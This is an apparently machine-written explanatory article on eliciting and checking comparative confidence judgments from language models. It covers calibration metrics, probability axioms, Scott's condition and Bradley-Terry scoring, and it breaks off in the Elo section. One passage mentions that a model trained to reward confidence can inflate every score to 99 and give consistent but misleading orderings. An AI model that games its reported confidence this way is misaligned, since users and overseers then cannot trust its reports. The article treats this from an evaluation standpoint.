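# Eliciting and checking comparative confidence judgments from language models

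## What a comparative confidence judgment is, and why anyone asks for one

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) at a time. Its answers are often right, but the wrong ones read much like the right ones. People who rely on the answers want some indication of how likely each one is to be correct, so they can check the doubtful ones or hand them to a human expert. The usual way to get this is to ask the model for a number, but one can also ask it for a comparison.

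Suppose a model has answered two questions, giving Canberra as the capital of Australia and 1494 as the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, used prompts for both numerical scores and comparisons. With the first kind, the model gives an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and it might return 0.95 for both Canberra and 1494. The second kind shows the model both questions with its answers, followed by "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The model might pick the capital. This choice ranks the two answers, which the equal scores do not, but it lacks the scores' information about how confident the model is in each answer. Both could be near certain, or both could be guesses.

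A comparative confidence judgment is a statement, without a number, that one claim, event or answer is more likely to be true than another. Numeric confidence is a probability or score that a model states for a single claim or answer.

### Kinds of comparison

The Canberra example is an own-answer comparison, a judgment about which of two questions the model is more likely to have answered correctly. The answer key determines whether the judgment is right. A model can answer many questions correctly and still do badly at this comparison if it can't distinguish its reliable answers from its guesses.

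In an event comparison, a model judges which of two claims about the world is more likely to be true. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde had models make 870 judgments about which of two live Kickstarter campaigns would raise more money, covering every pairing of 30 projects in both orders. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked which of two research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. The outcome can also be an existing fact, as in "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", a question from Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. In these cases the two claims are rivals ("A will raise more", "B will raise more"), and by choosing one the model ranks it as more likely. The plain form of the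 comparison concerns two events that could both happen, or neither, as in "Is a recession this year more likely than a change of government?"

A model can also compare candidate answers to one question. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model two of its own solutions to the same programming or mathematics problem and had it rate them together, each from 1 to 10. Because both solutions address the same problem, its difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. A model comparing its answers to two different questions has to account for difficulty, so a model that does well at one kind of comparison may not do well at the other. The distinction between "more likely correct" and "better" is also less clear here, because Singh and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of solution quality.

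These differ from preference judgments, which answer "which is better?" or "which is worse?". Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Researchers can study whether such choices fit a single ranking, but no later event will show that a choice was mistaken. Mule and colleagues make a similar distinction in research evaluation, where a model's judgment that an idea is novel or exciting is subjective, and a novel idea can still fail when someone runs the experiment. Much of the evidence on inconsistent comparisons comes from preference judgments, so it applies to judgments of likelihood only by analogy.

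### Ways to read a judgment off a model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) told models to answer a question and then give an integer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

The simplest way to measure a model's preference in a comparison is to run the prompt once and record the pick. A model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so a second run may give a different pick. Repeating the prompt and taking the share of runs that favour A gives a graded measure, though a coarse one. For example, four runs can yield only 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. Researchers use the same method on ordinary questions, taking the share of repeated answers that agree as a confidence score, so the model doesn't have to state one.

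The remaining method skips the sampling and reads the distribution itself. Wasson and colleagues labelled the two options 1 and 2, asked for only a number in reply, and took the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as its first token. With option A labelled 1, the strength of the choice is

P(A over B) = p("1") / (p("1") + p("2")).

If "1" has probability 0.72 and "2" has 0.24, the result is 0.75. Wasson and colleagues then swapped the options and asked again, because models show position bias, a tendency to choose an item based on its place in the prompt. If A scores 0.75 when listed first and 0.45 when listed second, the model's pick depends on the order, which a single prompt would not have revealed. The method required them to run every model with reasoning switched off, because the first token comes before any written reasoning, and to leave out Anthropic's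 Claude, which does not provide token probabilities.

These readings don't all measure the same thing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small open models for their confidence as an integer and also as one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They also let the models answer or pass, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Under those rules, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models gave a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 integer replies, but they passed on 27% of those same questions.

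Token probabilities are also sensitive to the text that precedes an answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they measured the probability of its tokens. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, that change reversed whether token probabilities or stated numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated numbers predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than they predicted whether the answer was right, which is a reason to doubt that they are estimates of correctness at all. A claim that comparisons beat numbers therefore means little unless we know how the experimenters measured each.

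### Calibration and discrimination

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two properties of confidence scores. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so three quarters of the answers given 75% confidence should be right. Discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, is the degree to which correct answers receive higher confidence than incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values.

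The standard summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Lower is better.

A hypothetical model has answered six questions, four of them correctly. The table gives the scores for the model's stated confidences and for a baseline that assigns its overall accuracy, 4/6, to every answer.

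| | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | ECE | AUROC | Selective AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Same number throughout | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In the first row, four answers have a confidence of 0.95 and three of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The answer at 0.85 is right (gap 0.15) and the answer at 0.65 is wrong (gap 0.65). The ECE is the weighted average of these gaps, (4 × 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.65) / 6 = 0.27. The lazy alternative has an ECE of zero but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

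AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. As a threshold moves down from the top of the confidence scale, the curve plots the share of correct answers above the threshold (vertical axis) against the share of incorrect answers above it (horizontal axis). Each incorrect answer the threshold passes moves the curve one step to the right, at a height equal to the share of correct answers ranked above that answer. The area is the average of these heights, which equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

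The example has 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The wrong answer at 0.95 ties with three correct ones and ranks above the fourth, so its four pairs score 1.5 points. The wrong answer at 0.65 ranks below all four correct ones, so its pairs score 4 points. AUROC is therefore 5.5/8, or 0.69.

This puts numeric confidence and comparisons on the same scale. Suppose we show the model the same eight pairs and ask which answer in each pair it is surer of. If it picks the correct answer in seven of them, its accuracy is 0.88, which can be compared directly with the 0.69. Counting a tie as half a point favors neither method, because a random forced choice also earns half a point on average. The other seven of the fifteen possible pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones, so the answer key can't be used to score the model's pick.

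Selective-classification AUC is closer to how people use confidence. It is the model's accuracy when it answers only the fraction c of questions on which its confidence is highest, averaged over all values of c. Shrivastava and colleagues break ties by adding a little random noise to each score. In the example, the four answers at 0.95 come first in random order, so the expected accuracy is 0.75 at each of the first four steps. Accuracy then rises to 0.80 with five answers and falls to 0.67 with all six, for an average of 0.74. A perfect ordering would reach 0.91 and an uninformative one 0.67. Unlike AUROC, this measure rises with the model's overall accuracy, so a gap of a few points between two methods means most when both score the same set of answers.

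In practice, a low ECE can hide poor discrimination. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared the five confidence labels, converted to calibrated probabilities, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. The labels had better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but worse resolution (0.032 against 0.064). Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence. The labels' probabilities stayed close to the overall rate of right answers, much like those of the lazy alternative in the table. Good discrimination can also occur with poor calibration. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5 was clearly overconfident despite an AUROC of 0.78.

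Comparisons give only an order, so they have no calibration of their own. Halving every number in the table's first row would change the ECE but not the order or the AUROC. Converting comparisons into probabilities requires outside information, such as how often the model is right.

### The bunching of stated confidence

People turned to comparisons largely because the confidence scores that models state cluster on a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews to be labelled positive or negative. The model gave only eight distinct confidence scores across the whole dataset, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. Over four datasets, its five most common scores made up 92% of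 the total on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved the same way.

Gaps between a model's confidence values limit the thresholds a user can set. On SST-2, discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Getting above 98% required discarding 39.7%, because there was no confidence value in between to use as a threshold.

Dai and Wang found the same in later and larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2's most common confidence was 95, and 85% of those answers were correct. None of the six main models used more than 28 of the 101 available values.

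Shrivastava and colleagues began with a similar observation about GPT-4, which gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the examples across 12 datasets. They suggest that training text contains few examples of people distinguishing 85% confidence from 90%, and that it is easier for a model to choose which of two questions it is more confident about. They therefore turned many such comparisons into a score for each answer. Singh and colleagues make the related argument that scores given in isolation have no common scale.

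Both arguments are plausible, but bunching alone supports them less than it seems to. The six models that Dai and Wang tested still had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, so a few distinct values can preserve much of the order. Where token probabilities are available, another repair takes less computation. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced each stated number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On SST-2, this raised the number of distinct values from eight to 630 and cut the share of answers that had to be discarded to reach 98% accuracy from 39.7% to 28.1%. But average AUROC over the four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the finer numbers gave users more possible cutoffs but separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better. To improve on that, comparisons have to elicit information that the numbers lack.

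Comparing two probabilities may not be easier for a model than estimating one directly, though it often is for a person. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) reports an experiment in which models judged which of two unrelated text samples had the higher probability. The resulting scores were no better than those obtained by asking for the probability directly. The paper's explanation is that the model still has to work through both samples, so the comparison saves no reasoning, and that judgments across unrelated passages are noisy.

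So the case for comparisons has to rest on how they perform. The first question is reliability, meaning whether a model's comparisons pick the correct answer from a mixed pair more often than if we went by its stated numbers. The second is transitivity, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A fixed set of numbers is always transitive, but separate comparisons can form a cycle. The third is resistance to gaming. A model whose training rewards a confident tone can put 99 on everything, and comparisons prevent this because one answer can rise only if another falls. The model can still give a misleading order, and that order can be perfectly consistent, so consistency is only limited evidence of honesty, even if one grants that a model has beliefs to be honest about.

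## What probability theory requires of "more likely than"

Probability theory requires more of a set of comparisons than transitivity, because events can contain or exclude one another, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events must add. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who regarded probability as one person's degree of belief, set out the conditions in 1931. He hoped to derive numerical probabilities from judgments of "more likely than" alone.

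The theory begins with a list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. In an election with five candidates, the outcomes are 1 to 5, according to who wins. An event is a set of outcomes, so {1, 3} is the event that candidate 1 or candidate 3 wins. The empty event ∅ can't happen, and the event Ω, which contains every outcome, must. A ≿ B means that A is at least as likely as B. A ≻ B means that A is strictly more likely, and A ∼ B that the two are equally likely. In the form given by Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, a survey of the philosophy of the subject, de Finetti's axioms are:

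- Completeness: for any two events, A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Non-negativity: A ≿ ∅ for every event A.
- Additivity: if C shares no outcome with A or with B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ C ≿ B ∪ C, where A ∪ C is the event that A or C happens.

A further condition, Ω ≻ ∅, requires the certain event to be more likely than the impossible one, which rules out the order in which all events are equally likely. Every probability function produces an order that obeys these axioms. Additivity holds, for example, because adding p(C) to both sides of an inequality doesn't change which side is larger.

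Additivity distinguishes a ranking by likelihood from other kinds of ranking. A ranking of acts by how wrong they are, like the one Wasson and colleagues looked for, can be complete and transitive, but it has no obvious counterpart to adding a disjoint event to both sides of a comparison. Preference judgments therefore share the transitivity requirement with likelihood judgments, but little else.

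### Rules a tester can use

A tester can derive several simple checks from the axioms, none of which requires knowing what will actually happen.

Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" is never more likely than A. We can derive this by splitting A into the part where B also happens (A ∩ B) and the part where it doesn't (A \ B). Non-negativity gives A \ B ≿ ∅. The event A ∩ B shares no outcome with either side, so additivity lets us add it to both, which gives A ≿ A ∩ B. The same argument works whenever one event implies another, as "candidate 1 wins by a landslide" implies "candidate 1 wins".

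Under the complement rule, if A ≻ B, then not-B ≻ not-A. This follows from additivity, which lets us remove the outcomes that A and B share, leaving A \ B ≻ B \ A. By additivity, we can also add the outcomes that belong to neither event to both sides. The left side is then everything outside B, and the right side is everything outside A.

The table lists these rules with answers about the election that would break them.

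| Rule | Answers that break it | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the options doesn't matter | 1 over 2 when 1 is listed first, 2 over 1 when 2 is listed first | 2 |
| Transitivity | 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1 | 3 |
| Conjunction | "1 wins by a landslide" over "1 wins" | 1 |
| Complement | "1 wins" over "2 wins", and "1 loses" over "2 loses" | 2 |
| Adding a disjoint event | "1 wins" over "2 wins", and "2 or 3 wins" over "1 or 3 wins" | 2 |

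Transitivity is the weakest of these checks, although researchers often use it. Three comparisons among three items have eight possible patterns of answers, and only two are cycles, so a model that picked at random would pass three times in four. It would pass each of the other checks half the time.

All five rules apply to event comparisons. For own-answer comparisons, the events are "my answer to this question is correct" and "my answer to that one is correct", and the complement rule provides a test. If a model picks its first answer as more likely to be right, it should pick the second when asked which is more likely to be wrong. The disjoint-addition rule is harder to apply to own-answer comparisons because two answers to unrelated questions can both be right.

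People break the conjunction rule too, and the best-known demonstration asked for a ranking rather than numerical probabilities. In their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Their subjects ranked eight statements about her by probability, and 85% put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Another group compared only those two statements, and 85% of them also judged the conjunction more probable.

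One objection is that "Linda is a bank teller" seems to mean that she is not a feminist when it appears next to the longer statement. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version that added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement, and a majority still made the error. Their explanation is that people judge how well each statement resembles the description of Linda, and a feminist bank teller resembles it better. In a similar problem about a health survey, people made the error much less often when asked how many people out of 100 fell into each group.

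The Linda problem shows that asking "which is more probable?" doesn't guarantee an answer about probability. It tests how people compare events, so it doesn't show how often models make the same mistake. Testing a model requires new cases, because the original appears in so many textbooks and articles that the model may have memorized the right answer.

### An order that no probabilities fit

De Finetti conjectured that every order on finitely many outcomes that obeys his axioms has a matching probability function p, meaning that A ≿ B exactly when p(A) ≥ p(B). Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes in 1959. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) notes that every such order on four or fewer outcomes does have a matching probability function.

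Stelzer (1967), in *Some Results Concerning Subjective Probability Structures with Semiorders*, shows how to build the example out of ordinary numbers. Give candidates 1 to 5 the weights 0.9, 2, 2.9, 3.9 and 6, and rank every event by its total weight. (Dividing each weight by 15.7, their sum, would turn them into probabilities.) Four of the resulting comparisons are close calls:

| More likely | Weight | Less likely | Weight |
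|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | 3.9 | {1, 3} | 3.8 |
| {2, 3} | 4.9 | {1, 4} | 4.8 |
| {1, 5} | 6.9 | {3, 4} | 6.8 |
| {2, 5} | 8.0 | {1, 3, 4} | 7.7 |

So far the order satisfies all the axioms, because it comes from a probability function. If we reverse only the last comparison, so that {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 5}, the order stays transitive. No other event has a weight between 7.7 and 8.0, so the two events were neighbors in the ranking and have just swapped places. The order also still satisfies additivity, because the two events share no outcome that could be removed from both sides, and together they contain all five outcomes, so none is left to add to both. Stelzer confirmed this by having an IBM 7090 check the axioms one at a time.

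But no probabilities fit the new order. If p1 to p5 are the candidates' chances of winning, the four comparisons require:

- p4 > p1 + p3
- p2 + p3 > p1 + p4
- p1 + p5 > p3 + p4
- p1 + p3 + p4 > p2 + p5

Adding the four comparisons gives 2p1 + p2 + 2p3 + 2p4 + p5 on both sides, so this quantity would have to be larger than itself. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, lists a complete order on the 32 events that contains these four comparisons. The sums are also equal if all four are reversed, putting {4} below {1, 3}, {2, 3} below {1, 4}, {1, 5} below {3, 4} and {1, 3, 4} below {2, 5}. Delgrande, Renne and Sack (2019), in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, present this reversed version with different labels.

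A model that gave these answers would pass every check in the earlier table. The contradiction appears only when all four comparisons are checked together, because any three of them are compatible with some probability function. The whole order is transitive and even satisfies additivity, but it is still incoherent.

### Scott's condition

The logician Dana Scott published a condition in 1964 that closes the gap, simplifying one that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had found. It applies to two lists of events of the same length, X1 to Xn and Y1 to Yn, in which each outcome appears as often in one list as in the other. In the example, the left-hand events are {4}, {2, 3}, {1, 5} and {1, 3, 4}. Outcomes 1, 3 and 4 appear twice each and outcomes 2 and 5 once each, as they do in the right-hand events. Whoever wins the election, the two lists will therefore contain the same number of true events.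 Scott's condition is that if Xi ≿ Yi for every i, then Yi ≿ Xi for every i. This rules out judging each event in one list at least as likely as its partner in the other, and at least one strictly more likely.

Scott's theorem is that an order on finitely many outcomes has a matching probability function if and only if it satisfies this condition along with completeness, non-negativity and Ω ≻ ∅. Transitivity and additivity need not be listed as axioms because they follow from the condition. In a circular triad, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. The events on the left are A, B and C, and those on the right are B, C and A, so the lists balance and the condition rules out the cycle. It rules out a violation of additivity in the same way, with A and B ∪ C in one list and B and A ∪ C in the other. The tester's rules and the five-outcome example are therefore all instances of this condition.

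Each comparison is a linear inequality in the probabilities of the outcomes. A finite set of these inequalities has no solution only if some of them, perhaps repeated, add up to a contradiction. Scott's condition excludes every such contradiction, so it is sufficient for a solution to exist.

Conder and Slinko study how many comparisons a tester must check together to find any contradiction in a strict order. De Finetti's axioms already rule out contradictions among two or three distinct comparisons. For five outcomes, it is enough to check sets of four as well, and for six outcomes, sets of up to five. Peter Fishburn conjectured that n outcomes would never need sets larger than n − 1, but Conder and Slinko found orders on seven outcomes whose smallest contradiction involves seven comparisons. The general upper limit is n + 1.

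A complete order on five outcomes involves 496 pairs of events, and one on ten involves 523,776, so a tester will only ever have some of the answers. Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, reviews a version of the condition that applies to whichever comparisons someone has made. Instead of searching through the sets by hand, the tester can have a computer look for probabilities that satisfy all the inequalities at once, which is a routine linear programming problem when the outcomes are listed. The problem gets harder when the events are logical combinations of sentences ("A and not B, or C"), because each new sentence can double the number of outcomes. *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) shows that deciding whether such comparisons are coherent is then NP-complete, as is deciding whether a logical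 formula can be true at all.

### How little an order fixes

A coherent order usually fits many different probability functions. Take an election with three candidates, and suppose that 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3. There are eight events and 28 pairs of them, but the axioms now settle every comparison except one, which is whether candidate 1 is more likely to win than the other two put together. If the answer is no, the complete order is

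{1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {1} ≻ {2} ≻ {3} ≻ ∅.

All three of these probability functions match it:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Two-way race | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| One favorite | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Given this order, p1 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, p2 between 1/4 and 1/2, and p3 between 0 and 1/3. Even after asking every possible question, someone who wanted to know whether candidate 3 had a serious chance would learn almost nothing from the order. If the answer had been yes, p1 would lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1.

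Ties are more informative than strict comparisons. If {1} ∼ {2, 3} and {2} ∼ {3}, the probabilities must be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Regoli explains that an order on n outcomes, all with positive probability, determines the probabilities only if it contains n − 1 independent ties. A model forced to pick a winner in each pair cannot report these ties.

De Finetti obtained numerical probabilities by adding events that the person considers equally likely, and later authors suggested using coin tosses. For example, we can ask whether candidate 1 winning is more likely than a random draw from the whole numbers 1 to 128 being 64 or lower. If the answer is yes, we replace 64 with 96, and if it is no, with 32. Seven such questions narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/128. The method replaces one numerical judgment with seven comparisons, but each comparison includes an event described by a number,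 so a model that handles numerical probabilities badly may handle these questions badly too.

### Why comparisons ought to fit a probability function

Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, uses a simple task to show what is wrong with an incoherent set of comparisons. A person chooses one proposition from each of several pairs, aiming to get as many true ones as possible. Given the four pairs from the five-candidate election, someone with the Kraft-Pratt-Seidenberg order chooses {4}, {2, 3}, {1, 5} and {1, 3, 4}. They expect more of these to be true than of the four they rejected, but the number of true propositions is the same in both groups whichever candidate wins.

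The mistake can also cost money. Suppose each ticket pays $1 if the event printed on it happens, and a person will pay one cent to exchange a ticket for one they consider strictly better. They start with tickets on {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 5}, and make four exchanges. The old and new sets both pay $2 if candidate 1, 3 or 4 wins and $1 if candidate 2 or 5 wins, so the person ends up four cents worse off whoever wins. An option is dominated if an available alternative does better whatever happens. Thomas Icard's 2016 paper *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* proves more generally that a person's preferred acts are systematically open to dominance if and only if no probability function can represent their comparisons.

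The argument assumes that the person prefers a bet on A to an equal bet on B whenever they think A is more likely, and that they judge each exchange by itself, without noticing the combined result of the series. The first assumption is doubtful for language models, because their choices can conflict with their stated judgments, as they did in Ghosh and colleagues' answer-or-pass test.

Snow also doubts that the argument shows incoherent beliefs to be irrational. Some people might rank events by their single most plausible outcome, so that {1, 2} and {1, 3} tie whenever outcome 1 is the most plausible of the three. This violates additivity if 2 is more plausible than 3. But when no two outcomes tie, one can mechanically translate all such comparisons into ones that fit a probability function, and back again, so it is hard to call one system reasonable and the other not. Snow objects instead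 that violating additivity serves the task badly. This conclusion is weaker, but it is enough for most uses of a model's confidence, since people deciding which answers to check are trying to pick out as many true ones as they can.

### Pairs with no answer

Completeness is the most disputed of the axioms. Konek reports having no opinion about which is more likely, that copper will cost more than £2 a pound in 2025 or that nickel will cost more than £3. This is different from thinking them equally likely. If the copper threshold dropped by a penny, the copper outcome would become slightly more probable. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then judge it more likely, while someone with no opinion might still have none.

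One reason to allow such gaps is that real people have them. Another is that a firm view may be a mistake when the evidence is vague, and completeness can amount to claiming information one doesn't have. Konek describes a natural replacement for the single probability function, a set of probability functions. A ≿ B holds when every function in the set makes A at least as probable as B. If some functions make A more probable and others make B more probable, the pair is incomparable.

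The set-based account allows gaps, but the comparisons a person does make can commit them to others. In one of Konek's examples, a game-show contestant thinks the car is more likely to be behind door a than door b, and more likely behind b than c, but has no view on anything else. Every probability function that assigns a higher value to a than to b also assigns a higher value to "a or c" than to "b or c", so the contestant is committed to that comparison too. They can leave open whether a is more likely than "b or c", because the probability functions that fit their two original comparisons differ on that.

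Most prompts in the experiments make the model choose. If the model has no judgment about three pairs, its answers may form a cycle without revealing any contradictory judgments. Offering "can't say" as an option would separate missing judgments from contradictory ones, but a model could then avoid inconsistency by always choosing it. A fair test therefore has to report how often the model abstains as well as how often it contradicts itself.

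### Whether comparisons or numbers come first

Many writers have thought comparisons more basic than numerical probabilities. Ibeling and colleagues quote the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who called comparisons "the primordial intuition of probability", and mention the common view that people's comparative judgments are more reliable and more stable over time than their point estimates. If comparisons are more basic, we construct numerical probabilities from them, and asking for a number directly is a mistake.

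Konek sets out three accounts of credence, or numerical degree of belief. The measurement-theoretic account, held by Koopman among others, treats credences like lengths in meters, as a convenient numerical record of a structure of comparisons that exists without them. Any probability function that matches the comparisons is as good as any other, so in the three-candidate election there would be no fact about whether someone gave candidate 3 a 3% or a 32% chance. On the decision-theoretic account, which de Finetti later adopted, someone's credence in A is the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, and comparisons have no special role in defining it. Konek's own proposal, epistemic interpretivism, treats credences as the estimates of truth that make the best sense of a person's comparisons, even if the person never made any estimates.

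The philosopher Alan Hájek objects to moving too quickly from comparisons to numbers. Suppose someone's preferences fit the theory that warring voodoo spirits live inside them, with more spirits favoring A than B whenever they prefer A to B. The fit doesn't show that the spirits exist. Likewise, finding a probability function that matches a person's comparisons doesn't show that they have those probabilities in their head. Konek agrees that this inference is invalid by itself, but replies that defenders of the approach add a theory of what credences are and then argue that the matching function fits that theory.

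The objection applies to a model whose comparisons pass every test in this section. Its answers would fit a single probability function, and one could use that function to predict its other comparisons, but the fit wouldn't show that the model contains anything like those probabilities.

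## From many comparisons to a ranking or a score

De Finetti's axioms assume that every comparison has a fixed result, but a language model's comparisons are noisy. The model might pick A over B in seven runs out of ten, or favor whichever answer the prompt lists first. To turn such choices into a ranking, an experimenter has to decide how to collect them and then fit a statistical model to them.

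### Collecting the comparisons

Asking a model for numeric confidence scores takes one call per item. Comparisons can take far more calls, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders doubles the count.

| Items | Calls for one number each | Every pair, one order | Every pair, both orders | Ten opponents each, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 870 | 300 |
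| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 999,000 | 10,000 |

The last column is a sparse design, in which each item is compared with only a few others. This works because we can infer some comparisons from others. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, we can place A above C without comparing them directly. The pairs do have to connect all the items, because we can't rank two groups against each other if no item in one is ever compared with an item in the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews how sparse a design can be. When the experimenter draws pairs at random, the number of opponents per item only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

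One can also use earlier answers to choose the next pair to compare. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) fit provisional scores, ask about the pair whose order is most likely to be wrong, and then refit the scores. Their models judged the quality of machine-written summaries and stories, and the method needed about half as many comparisons.

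Asking about each pair in both orders helps correct for position bias. In the earlier example, the model gives A a probability of 0.75 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, which average to 0.60. Another approach, from sports statistics, adds a "home advantage" to the score of whichever item comes first. In log-odds, the two probabilities are 1.10 and −0.20. A's lead is their average, 0.45, and the advantage of coming first is half their difference, 0.65. The experimenter can use one estimate of this advantage for all the pairs, and so show each pair in only one order, chosen at random. This halves the number of queries, but it assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair.

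Neither correction can recover a judgment the model didn't make. If a model always picks the first item, averaging over the two orders makes every pair a tie. It is therefore worth reporting how often the winner changes when the order is reversed.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to allow ties. A forced choice hides whether the model is slightly more confident in one option or equally confident in both, but a model that is allowed to answer "equal" may do so whenever the question is hard. Reported ties need not be transitive, unlike the ties in de Finetti's theory, where A ∼ B and B ∼ C require A ∼ C. For example, someone tasting three cups of coffee, each slightly sweeter than the last, might be unable to tell neighboring cups apart and still find the third sweeter than the first.

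Finally, one can repeat each question. Repetition averages out the randomness of sampling, but not a bias that affects every run.

### From choices to scores

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of noisy comparisons in 1927. Each item has a fixed position on a scale, but the judge's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal curve around that position. The judge picks the item that makes the stronger impression. In the simplest version, known as Case V, all impressions vary independently and by the same amount, with standard deviation σ. The probability that A beats B is then

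P(A over B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√2)),

where s_A and s_B are the positions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent impressions varies more than either one does.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which is easier to work with and gives very similar results:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

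A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Researchers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With those scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

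Suppose a model has compared five of its answers, A to E. A beat all the others, B beat C and D, C beat D and E, D beat E, and E beat B. The answers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Leaving A aside for now, B and C share one score because they have equal wins, and D and E share a lower one. B's expected wins are ½ against C plus 2p against D and E, where p is its chance of beating either. Setting this equal to B's actual 2 wins gives p = ¾, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.10. On these scores E would beat B one time in four, so its actual win counts as an ordinary upset.

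B and C tie here even though B beat C. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the same as the order by number of wins. The model is more useful in sparse designs, where some items face stronger opponents than others.

Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players, update the scores after each comparison:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

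new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

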